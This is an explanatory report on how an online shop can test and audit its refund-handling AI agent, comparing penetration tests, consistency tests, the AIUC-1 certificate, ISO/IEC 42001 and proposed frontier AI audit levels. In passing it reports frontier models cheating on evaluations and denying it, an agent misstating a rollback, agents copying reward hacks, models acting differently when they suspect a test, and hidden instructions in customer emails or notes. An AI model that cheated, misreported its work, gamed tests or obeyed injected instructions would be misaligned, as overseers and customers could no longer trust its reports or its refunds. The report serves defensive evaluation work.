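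The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Hacking tasks may encourage rule-breaking more than refund tasks do, but this result and Replit's false statement about the rollback are both reasons to check system logs instead of relying on the agent's own account.

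Those logs are usually still trustworthy. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, including five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent in the listed incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

An agent may also behave worse after reading a record of earlier shortcuts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Labelling the cheat as rejected helped little, and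 most agents still copied it. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

Vaid studied teams of agents, but the refund agent's notes might have a similar effect. If it once closed a complaint without looking up the order and recorded that this had worked, later sessions would start with that example in the input. Testers who restore clean notes before every run, as they should when measuring an attack, would never see the habit develop. They need a second test that lets the notes build up over several weeks of ordinary emails.

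### Right once and right every time

The owner of an agent needs it to do the job properly every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each task succeeds with probability p and the results are independent, the chance that all k tasks succeed is p^k, which falls as k grows. For example, a refund agent that handles 99.9% of emails correctly and receives 500 a day would get through a whole day without a mistake only 61% of the time.

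In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on easy questions. They wrote 544 prompts in groups of four close variants, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and all five could get at least one right answer in every group. But when the researchers required consistent success across repeated runs and variants, the average fell to 85.8%, and the best model scored 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 had a gap of 80 percentage points between what it could do at least once and what it did reliably.

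These results overstate how unreliable the models are on typical work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters less for the refund agent because it mostly reads text. But Kelly and colleagues tested single questions without tools, whereas an agent has to get a series of steps right. The shop therefore can't use the exam to estimate its agent's error rate, though it can copy the exam's design.

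A consistency test for the refund agent could start with 50 honest complaints, each worded four ways, and run every version four times. At the earlier assumed price of 10 cents per run, the 800 runs would cost $80. Code would compare every payment with the amount the shop's policy allows. If the agent grants a refund for a late parcel when the complaint is worded one way and refuses it when worded another, the shop has found a fault that no attack would have revealed.

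The testers should also simulate faults. They could make the order lookup return nothing, as Lemkin's database queries reportedly did, or let a payment succeed but delay the confirmation. An agent that pays again because it hasn't seen a confirmation could cost the shop a lot of money. Web developers have long guarded against double payments by giving each transaction a unique number and refusing to process it twice, and that would work here too.

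### Models that suspect a test

Even a well-designed test may measure the wrong behaviour if the model treats it as a test. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being evaluated, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

A model that suspects it is being tested may still act as it otherwise would. But if it behaves more carefully, a clean result will make the agent look safer than it is in use. The refund agent's test would contain many hints, such as customers with no order history, an empty set of notes, or a payment service whose confirmations don't match any later record. AIAIAI.FYI advises developers to make tool responses and data realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal the test.

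Realistic data can only reduce the problem, since the testers can't be sure what the model will pick up on. It also helps to compare the test runs with the agent's live logs. If the agent looked up the order before paying in every test run but skips the lookup in 5% of real cases, the test was a poor guide. Monitoring agents in use may be getting harder too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from its pre-deployment testing that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. Limits in ordinary code avoid both problems. For example, a payment service that blocks second refunds on the same order will do so whether or not the model suspects a test.

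### Whether this belongs in a security test

Security firms have a fair case for leaving this testing to reliability or safety testers. It needs different skills, because the tester has to know the shop's refund policy well enough to write hundreds of realistic complaints and correct answers. Two testers who spend five of their ten days on emails from honest customers will also find fewer ways in for an attacker, and a firm that promises to cover both may do neither properly.

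To a buyer, Lemkin's loss would have been the same if a criminal had deleted his records. A shop that pays for a security assessment of its agent probably wants to know whether the agent could empty the refund account, and probably hasn't considered whether that would require an attacker. The security profession has encouraged buyers to expect assessments to cover damage without an attacker, since OWASP's list for agents includes Cascading Failures and Rogue Agents, and the AIUC-1 certificate covers reliability as well as security.

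The buyer's expectation seems reasonable, but meeting it requires a second test with its own budget rather than a longer penetration test. Permissions, confirmation steps and recovery should stay in the penetration test, because weaknesses there make both attacks and accidents worse, and security testers already know how to check them. Whoever understands the shop's business best, possibly its own staff, can run the consistency and fault tests with the same test cards and external limits as the security firm. If the shop buys only the penetration test, the summary for managers should state plainly that nobody has tested how the agent behaves on ordinary work. Otherwise a manager could easily read "no critical findings" as permission to let the agent run unattended.

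## An existing third-party audit: the AIUC-1 certificate

A company that buys an agent from someone else usually can't spend two weeks attacking it first, so it may ask for a certificate instead. AIUC-1, one of the few certificates designed for agents, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had launched with $15 million from investors to build insurance, audits and certification for businesses that use agents. Vendors now advertise the certificate. In November 2026, BlackLine, which makes software for finance departments, said it was the first company of its type to earn one (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

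The certificate is a serious attempt to meet this kind of buyer's needs, because the audit includes attacks on the agent as well as a review of the vendor's policies. But the public can learn little about what any one certificate covers, and AIUC has a financial interest in almost every stage of the process.

### What the standard asks for

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces the July 2026 release of the standard, which has 51 requirements in six domains. AIUC submitted the document that same month to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

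| Domain | Requirements | What one of them would mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | One customer can't see another's orders |
| Security | 10 | A third party tries to hijack the agent at least every three months |
| Safety | 12 | The agent doesn't insult customers or give medical advice |
| Reliability | 4 | The shop restricts what the refund tool can do |
| Accountability | 15 | A named person approves any change of model |
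| Society | 2 | The model's developer has tested whether it could help with cyberattacks |

Each requirement lists controls that a company should have, and most add others that it may have. Under the requirement on unsafe tool calls, for example, a company should check each call before it runs, cap transactions and log everything, but human approval for sensitive actions is optional. Some whole requirements are optional too, including the one on letting users pause or stop the system. That is odd, because in the same submission AIUC lists a tested way for staff to pause an agent among eight outcomes that financial institutions should aim for. The standard's plans for handling failures mention freezing the system, but only as an example.

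The controls on tools are well chosen. AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as its worked example, and an auditor who followed it would ask what stops the refund agent from paying one customer 100 times. However, no requirement in the July release specifically covers an agent's memory. An auditor could work through all 51 requirements without asking what the agent writes in its notes, although the attacks might still uncover a false approval there.

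Six of the requirements call for outside tests at least every three months. They cover attacks on the agent, harmful outputs, outputs beyond its purpose, risks the company has defined for itself, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and tool calls. This is much more frequent than a yearly penetration test, and it suits a target that changes often. But if the vendor switches to a new model the day after a test, an outsider might not test the new version for three months, although the requirements do call for internal testing and a sign-off. AIUC advises financial institutions to reassess the affected parts of a system whenever the model, tools or permissions change, which would be a better rule.

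### From application to certificate

Schellman, the testing and audit firm whose advice on scoping came up earlier, became the first AIUC-1 auditor in February 2026. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) puts the usual time at four to eight weeks once the scope is settled. The whole process goes roughly like this:

1. *Scope.* The vendor decides which agent to put forward. Vendors with several typically start with the riskiest.
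2. *Gap assessment.* AIUC goes through the vendor's policies, technical documents and safeguards and identifies what is missing.
3. *Repairs.* AIUC helps the vendor fill the gaps, including the technical ones.
4. *Technical tests.* AIUC attacks the agent, looking for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, hallucinations and harmful outputs.
5. *Audit.* The auditor compares the evidence with the standard and writes a report.
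6. *Certificate.* AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

AIUC then repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns after a year.

AIUC is responsible for the attacks, and the auditor reviews controls. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* calls the auditor's part the "Operational Controls Audit" and says it covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls. This can involve technical work, since Sensiba, another audit firm, says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. According to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, the auditor's report goes to AIUC, which makes the final decision.

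Steps 3 and 4 create a conflict of interest because AIUC helps build the safeguards and then tests whether they work. Schellman, the audit firm, says it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, a separation that AIUC doesn't keep.

AIUC almost certainly accredits AIUC-1 auditors itself, though sources disagree. The security executive Lenny Zeltser says it does in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, and AIUC refers to "AIUC-1-accredited" auditors. A wiki, ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, instead calls Schellman the first "ANAB-accredited AIUC-1 auditor". ANAB is a US board that accredits certification bodies, and its accreditation would mean that someone outside the scheme had checked the auditor's competence for this work. The firms' own pages don't support the wiki's claim. Schellman (2026) mentions ANAB only for ISO/IEC 42001, a different standard, and calls the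 firm an "authorized auditor" of AIUC-1. BSI and Sensiba also list their ANAB accreditation under ISO/IEC 42001.

AIUC's accreditation involves some checking. Sensiba has only provisional status until it completes a witness audit, which is carried out under observation. But no outside body seems to check AIUC.

### What the public can learn about ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get the certificate, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Public accounts of the certification contain little of what a tester would want to know.

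| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Which agent? | ElevenAgents, a platform for voice agents |
| Which model version? | Not given |
| Which tools could the agent use? | Not given |
| What data could it reach? | Not given |
| How many attacks succeeded, out of how many? | Not given |
| What was the pass mark? | Not given, and the July 2026 standard contains none |
| What does the related insurance cover? | Financial loss from hallucinations, and data leaks |

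The first answer is less helpful than it looks. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenAgents powers more than three million voice agents, for work such as customer support, sales and scheduling. AIUC can't have tested them all, so it presumably tested the platform's shared safeguards on one or a few examples. That is useful evidence about the platform. But if the online shop built a telephone version of its refund agent on ElevenAgents, it couldn't learn from the certificate whether its own refund limits worked.

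AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a particular use of the product is properly configured, and that assurance doesn't guarantee safety. It also wrote that any outside assessment should be transparent about its scope, testing methods, findings and limitations, but the public record on ElevenLabs contains little of this information.

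A customer may be able to learn more than the public. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The good reasons for not publishing a successful attack don't apply to success rates and numbers of attempts, which Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models without giving attackers much help.

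It is also unclear what happens to an agent that fails a quarterly test. Mindgard found no published procedure for repairs or a grace period. A buyer therefore can't tell whether an agent with a current certificate passed its last test, or failed it and is still being fixed.

### What 5,000 simulations can show

AIUC-1 includes a library of more than 5,000 attack scenarios based on real incidents. According to Mindgard, the number refers to coverage across categories, so many of the scenarios are variants of the same attack. Mindgard sells a product for testing agents continuously, but the distinction is fair, and it means the library contains far fewer distinct attacks than scenarios.

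Suppose an agent faces 5,000 scenarios once each and resists them all. If the scenarios were independent and a fair sample of real attacks, the true attack success rate would be below about 0.06% at 95% confidence. But the library covers several kinds of failure. If it divides evenly among five, only 1,000 scenarios concern prompt injection, and the upper limit for that risk rises to 0.3%. If those 1,000 are really 20 techniques in 50 wordings each, the limit could be near 14%, the same as after 20 independent scenarios with no failures.

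The scenarios also have to suit the agent. If only 100 of the 5,000 could trigger a refund, the audit would have about a 90% chance of missing a refund flaw that works once in 1,000 attempts.

Nobody outside the process knows whether a certified agent resisted every attack. If 1% of the scenarios succeeded, that would be 50 attacks. Whether an agent with that score gets a certificate depends on the unpublished pass mark, and it should depend on what the 50 attacks achieved.

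A fixed library can also miss weaknesses that new attacks would find, as CAISI's experiment showed. Mindgard says that human testers typically supplement the scripted scenarios, and their work may be more informative than the scripts. A buyer would learn more from how many testers do this, and for how long, than from the size of the library.

The simulations are probably most useful for detecting change. If five scenarios succeed in one quarter and 50 in the next, something has gone wrong with the agent, even if neither number is a good estimate of what a determined attacker could do. For that purpose, AIUC would need to keep much of the library the same between quarters while adding new attacks.

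### The vendor's choices and AIUC's roles

Zeltser, who has written about compliance certificates for years, raises three objections. The first is that the vendor chooses the scope. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", which lets the vendor choose which system to certify and where its boundary lies, including which tools and data fall inside it. (AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, but the July requirements don't include it.) A vendor could certify its safest agent and display the certificate on a website that sells all its agents.

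The client sets the scope of a penetration test too, but the client is usually also the one who reads the results, so a shop that excludes its payment service from the test mostly misleads itself. The readers of a certificate are the vendor's customers, who took no part in setting the scope and may never see the document that records it.

Zeltser's second objection is that the vendor also picks the auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and he writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC 2, an older and much more common assessment. At least seven firms are in the AIUC-1 market, counting BSI and those Sensiba lists. In Schellman's announcement, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani recommends the partnership partly because it makes certification "faster and more efficient". Speed is plainly part of the sales pitch, though this doesn't show that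 anyone has cut corners.

The third and most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser reports that Zack Korman, a security researcher, sees a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them. That practice contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

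The separate auditor partly addresses this. It checks the vendor's controls independently, and a firm such as BSI would risk its reputation in its other work by doing so carelessly. But no second party appears to repeat the attacks, so the evidence about hijacking comes from AIUC alone. If AIUC's library misses a type of attack, every certified agent may be vulnerable to it. AIUC has warned that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

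### Whether insurance makes the tests stricter

In reply to the comparison with credit ratings, AIUC's founders argue that the company has a financial reason to make its tests hard. It would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses, whereas a rating agency didn't pay when a bond it had rated highly defaulted.

The principle has support from people with no stake in AIUC. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting AI developers choose their own safety auditors is a conflict of interest, and that compulsory liability insurance would be better because insurers would risk their own money on their judgement. The amounts could be large, since Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC's policies cover losses of up to $50 million.

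However, the capital behind AIUC's insurance may not be its own. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs the policies and sets the prices, while a partner pays the claims. Beazley is one insurer named in that role. AIUC earns a commission, which may rise if losses are low. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) likewise reports that traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy.

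Suppose a vendor pays a $500,000 premium and AIUC keeps 15%, or $75,000 (these figures are invented). If the agent then causes a $50 million loss, the partner pays for it. AIUC would probably lose its bonus and might lose the partner, which could put a young company out of business. So AIUC does have a reason to avoid disasters, but it is weaker and less direct than the founders suggest in their reply. The partner has a stronger reason, but how much that helps depends on how closely the partner examines AIUC's tests.

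Insurance is a separate purchase, so AIUC and its partner face no claims over a certified vendor that doesn't buy it. An insurer can also protect itself without strict tests, by charging more or by excluding a risk. The policy for ElevenLabs covers financial loss from hallucinations and data leaks. If a certified agent harms people in a way its policy doesn't cover, the insurer pays nothing.

Insurers may well exclude AI risks from their policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of such exclusions, and says that insurers need auditable standards to turn the pricing of AI risk from guesswork into engineering. This is a good argument for something like AIUC-1, whose tests could eventually be compared with insurance claims. But while pricing is still guesswork, an insurer has no quick way to notice if the tests are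 too easy.

Insurance premiums may well get a chief executive's attention. Neely (2026) argues in *AIUC $40m*, written after AIUC raised a further $40 million, that they discipline companies faster than any framework document. But a premium reflects what the insurer expects to pay, which can differ greatly from the harm to a vendor's customers, so insurance pricing may not replace an audit.

Knowing how often certified agents lead to claims compared with similar uncertified ones, and how many applicants fail, would do much to settle the argument. Neither the founders nor the critics base their case on such figures. The failure rate should be easy for AIUC to publish, and a high one would be good evidence that its incentives work as the founders say.

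### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

Buyers often see AIUC-1 next to two better-established assessments, which answer different questions.

| | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A particular agent and its controls | An organisation's controls over its information systems | The system by which an organisation manages AI |
| Who sets the criteria | AIUC | AICPA, the US accountants' institute | ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies |
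| Who assesses | AIUC and an auditor it accredits | A licensed independent accountant | A certification body accredited by an outside board, such as ANAB |
| Result | A certificate | A report | A certificate |
| Requires attacks on the agent | Yes | No | No |

SOC 2 covers whether the refund agent's vendor controls access to its servers, but not the risks specific to agents. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AICPA opened a consultation on revising the criteria. That month AICPA also became AIUC's partner in a new assurance certification, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the certification as a combination of the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessments. AICPA's involvement gives AIUC-1 the backing of an established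 professional body, but it won't remove the main conflict of interest if AIUC still runs the attacks by itself.

ISO/IEC 42001 has a stronger accreditation system than AIUC-1. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The auditor first reviews the documents and design of the management system, then checks whether the system works in practice. The auditor might confirm that the shop has a process for approving new models and follows it, without sending the agent a malicious email.

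The wording of these certificates can easily mislead. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* gives a sample scope statement for an invented company whose product is the "Debra AI Agent". A customer who saw that name on the certificate might reasonably think somebody had tested the agent, when the auditor had certified only the system for managing it.

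## What an independent audit of an agent would require

A buyer who finds AIUC-1 too opaque, or too dependent on one company, might ask what a better audit would involve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes one in detail for companies that develop the most capable AI models. The proposal doesn't cover companies that only deploy someone else's model, such as the online shop. Much of it still works for the refund agent, but the shop can't give an auditor access to a model it doesn't own.

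### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require information that isn't public. The group proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
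|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; records of past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
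| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, its training data, and any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When it was published in January 2026, it judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-4 infeasible. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. For a buyer, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is probably the most useful to understand. At AAL-1 the auditor largely relies on the company's own account of how it works, while at AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the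 company's tests and confirms that the model being examined is the one customers use.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about one component and wrong about the overall risk. Three of their examples apply easily to the shop:

- *Looking at the best-behaved system.* The auditor approves the refund agent, while a stock-ordering agent that nobody mentioned uses the same database account with wider permissions.
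- *Configuration drift.* The model stays the same, but somebody adds a tool or rewrites the instructions, and the old results no longer describe the agent.
- *Safe parts, unsafe whole.* A refund tool with a $200 limit looks harmless, and so does a notes feature. Together they can turn one false approval into a payment on every order.

### Independence and payment

Under the proposal, a lead auditor can't directly own shares in the company being audited. The audit firm must keep its audits strictly separate from consulting, and it shouldn't depend on any single client for a large part of its income. Other professions often set this limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, although Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI may need a higher one because there are so few potential clients. People who move between auditors and developers should wait before working on an audit of their former employer.

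The fee can't depend on the result either. That rule alone achieves little, because an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. At AAL-3 and above, the money must come from someone other than the audited company. The proposal lists insurers, pools run by regulators, industry levies and business customers as possible sources, but doesn't choose among them.

Consulting for a client can compromise an auditor's independence. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so it was checking work it had helped to design. AIUC has a similar conflict when it helps a vendor repair its safeguards and then tests them. Two of the paper's many contributors work for AIUC, including its co-founder Rajiv Dattani, and others work for organisations that evaluate AI models. Because many of the contributors would gain from more demand for audits,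 the paper's case for auditing calls for some caution. Its independence rules are more credible, since AIUC would struggle to meet them with its own process.

The proposal also calls for a body to inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. This body would be modeled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. AIUC-1 appears to have no such body.

### When the deployer rents the model

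Brundage and colleagues write that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Read strictly, this means the shop can't get a fully credible audit until its provider does. The line between developer and deployer is a little blurred, because they count a company as a developer if it significantly extends a model, for instance by letting it use tools. The refund agent's model could already call tools, so the shop is probably just a deployer.

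The shop can give the auditor access to everything it controls, which includes the instructions, payment code, account permissions, notes, logs and staff. For a system this small, that could come close to the access an AAL-3 auditor gets. But the auditor can only send text to the model and read what comes back. This is less than AAL-1 offers, because the shop can't provide earlier versions of the model or switch off the provider's filters. A single level for the whole audit would therefore mislead readers, so the report should give separate levels for the shop's software and the model.

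The missing access matters much more for some claims than for others. If the shop has put the spending limit in its payment code, the claim "The agent can't pay more than $200 on one order" depends only on that code, which an auditor can read and test directly. The claim "A hidden instruction can't make the agent lie to a customer" depends on the model, whose behaviour the auditor can only sample. This is another reason to enforce the most important limits in code before hiring an auditor.

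It should also ask the provider for the results of any outside audit, hijacking rates with the number of attempts, and advance notice of changes. The provider may not offer much more. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, supports third-party assessment "where appropriate" as a complement to developers' internal work, which leaves developers free to refuse a small customer.

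Even the version name may not reliably identify the model. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have updated models in the middle of an evaluation and substituted weaker ones without notice when their servers were busy. They mention a tool, stampr-AI, that looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint". A simpler check would be to send the same hundred harmless complaints every night and look for a shift in the pattern of answers. This would catch a large change but could easily miss a small one.

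### What laws and standards ask for

Neither EU nor Californian law seems to require an outside test of an agent like this one. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies to model developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that sign it must undergo independent external evaluations, including after release, if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that complies with the Code is presumed to conform with the EU AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers hadn't signed by January 2026.

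The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, which don't include refunds for kettles. AI used to underwrite loans or decide who gets social benefits must pass a "conformity assessment". Article 43 of the Act lets the provider carry out this assessment itself, although Fortune (2026) describes it as external. Fortune also reports that some people read the Act and the Code as implying a need for independent auditors.

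California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to involve any. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing rules mostly require companies to have some kind of safety policy. An auditor can check that the policy exists and that staff follow it, but this is of little use if the policy is weak.

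NIST may eventually supply the standard that the law lacks. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reported in February that CAISI would lead work on agent security, identity and interoperability. The law firm Pillsbury lists testing and assurance among its themes and thinks the initiative could influence procurement and how companies vet suppliers.

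In November, NIST published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and it is taking comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026). Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes the taxonomy as a common language for later standards and practice guides. An auditor can use its terms but can't yet certify an agent against it.

NIST's work on identity could help auditors sooner. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a series on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. If the refund agent shares an account with the shop's employees, an auditor can't tell from the payment log which of them paid a suspicious refund.

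### Choosing who attacks the agent

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* helps buyers choose testers for both simple chatbots and agents that call tools. According to Help Net Security's summary, *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, good firms produce new findings with tests they wrote for the client, can reproduce attacks that take several turns, and have a person verify every serious finding. Warning signs include presenting a stock collection of jailbreak prompts as original work, promising complete coverage with one click, and, for agents, examining the model's answers but not its tool calls.

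The shop could apply this advice by asking for a sample report on another agent. If the report has no tool logs, run counts or findings specific to that client, the shop should probably look for another auditor.

CREST, a non-profit that accredits security firms, launched an accreditation for testing AI systems in August 2026, a month after Simpson (2026) announced it on CREST's website. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports that it covers the whole system, including instructions, memory, tools and any other systems that the AI's output affects. Firms must also hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. Requiring both seems sensible for agents, because EchoLeak and the OpenClaw attacks depended on knowledge of both AI systems and ordinary penetration testing.

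Accreditation applies to the testing firm and is not evidence about any particular agent. According to Tarre, CREST assesses a firm's skills, methods, quality controls and the evidence behind its conclusions. Tarre doesn't list who pays the firm, so a shop that wants an independent audit still has to deal with payment separately.

### An illustrative audit of the refund agent

The next table describes an audit the shop could commission. The last column shows which parts the sources recommend and which are inferred from the sources or the earlier cases.

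| Item | What the auditor does | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Writes down each claim and its pass mark before testing | Nobody can move the pass mark after seeing the results | Brundage and colleagues |
| Named configuration | Records the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and filters, and keeps a copy of the notes | A change in any of these can change what the agent does | Brundage and colleagues; copying the notes is inferred |
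| Access | Reads the instructions, logs, payment code and account permissions; interviews staff | The accounts may allow more than the documents describe | Brundage and colleagues; payment code and account permissions are inferred |
| Adapted attacks | Writes new attacks for this shop's tools and refund policy | In CAISI's experiment, new attacks succeeded 81% of the time and old ones 11% | Help Net Security; CAISI |
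| Changed records | Compares payments, orders, sent mail and notes before and after each run | A polite reply can hide a theft | Help Net Security on tool calls; the full comparison is inferred |
| Number of runs | Reports successes and runs for each attack, with 299 clean runs to rule out a 1% rate | A handful of failed attempts proves little | Inferred |
| Tests without an attacker | Sends honest complaints in several wordings and makes tools fail | A mistaken refund costs as much as a stolen one | Brundage and colleagues on unintended behaviour; the tests are inferred |
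| Recovery | Asks staff to stop the agent and restore a deleted test record | Replit's user learned only afterwards that a rollback would work | Inferred |
| Payment | Receives a fixed fee in advance, from the shop's insurer or customers if outsiders will rely on the result | The auditor can't lose money by reporting a failure | Brundage and colleagues; payment in advance is inferred |
| Publication | Publishes a summary that the shop may correct but not block | A shop could otherwise publish only good results | Brundage and colleagues on summaries and corrections; the right to publish is inferred |
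| End of validity | Withdraws the conclusion after a material change or serious incident, or after six months | The agent that passed may no longer exist | Brundage and colleagues; the six months are inferred |

OWASP's *AI security testing* similarly combines conventional penetration testing, attacks on the model, and checks that the model behaves as intended. An audit that used only one of these would miss much of what the others find.

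The auditor should fix the total number of runs beforehand and report every one, especially when an attack rarely works. Otherwise, someone could make the attack look harmless by restarting the count after every successful attack until 299 runs in a row are clean. If the true success rate is 1%, this takes about 1,900 runs on average, which would cost about $190 at 10 cents a run.

An agent can still be unsafe after an audit rules out a 1% attack success rate, because an attacker can try many times. If the shop blocks each sender after three suspicious emails, an attacker whose email works 1% of the time has about a 3% chance of success from one address. With 20 addresses, the chance rises to about 45%. The audit should test how the shop counts attempts as well as how often each attempt succeeds.

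A dishonest client could tighten the agent's limits for the audit and loosen them afterwards. In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss a "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose vehicles detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. The refund agent's auditor could compare the test configuration with the live one on a few unannounced dates. These checks wouldn't stop a client determined to cheat, but they would catch the more common case where an employee restores an old setting without thinking about the audit.

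Deciding when the audit expires is harder for an agent than for a website. The refund agent's notes change in every session, so if any change counted, the audit would expire within hours. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors haven't agreed on what counts as a material change. A workable rule might be that the audit expires when the shop changes the model, a tool, a permission or a refund limit. To account for gradual changes in the notes, the auditor could repeat a sample of the attacks every month using the current notes.

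### Reports from outsiders

Between audits, customers and researchers may find flaws that the auditor missed. Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbour for people who follow responsible disclosure practices and don't misuse data, so that AI companies' terms of service don't deter them. They don't want blanket immunity or a situation in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

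A company can do much of this without waiting for legislation, by publishing what outsiders may test, where to report a flaw, and a promise not to retaliate. For the shop, that could be a single web page that allows people to attack the agent using their own orders and requires them to return any money they obtain. The reporting address shouldn't be the customer inbox, because the refund agent would read the report there, including any malicious instruction the researcher quoted as evidence.

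Someone at the shop also has to decide which reports to pass to the model provider. The shop can fix the problem alone if a hidden instruction works because the payment code lacks a limit. But if the same wording also works on the model in other companies' agents, only the provider can do much about the cause, and the shop should tell the provider quickly. The auditor should read all these reports and customers' complaints, since a run of complaints about missing refunds may be the first sign that the agent has changed.

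### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

An audit on the scale of AAL-1 would make no sense for most shops. A smaller one might take two people three weeks, which comes to $60,000 at an assumed $2,000 per person per day. If the payment code limits total refunds to $2,000 a day, that fee equals the most that could be stolen through refunds in 30 days. A shop in this position should pay for a short test of the payment code instead of a full audit.

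If a vendor sells the same refund agent to 500 shops, each shop's share of the audit's cost would be $120. The shops could pay the auditor directly, which would make the auditor less dependent on the vendor. Each shop would still need a brief check of its own permissions and limits, because a shared audit can't cover those.

Companies may reasonably object to showing outsiders their logs and instructions. Other industries protect sensitive documents with nondisclosure agreements, monitored computers and isolated rooms. The shop could let the auditor read customers' emails only on its premises. It could also publish a redacted summary, with the auditor confirming that the redactions are fair. Brundage and colleagues report that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done something similar for a developer's safety document.

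Keeping the attacks secret is harder. The auditor can hide them from the shop until the test is over, but every malicious email passes through the provider's computers. If the provider trains its next model on those emails, they lose much of their value as a test. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to do this, but report that developers often decline. The auditor must therefore write some new attacks for each audit, which keeps the cost up.

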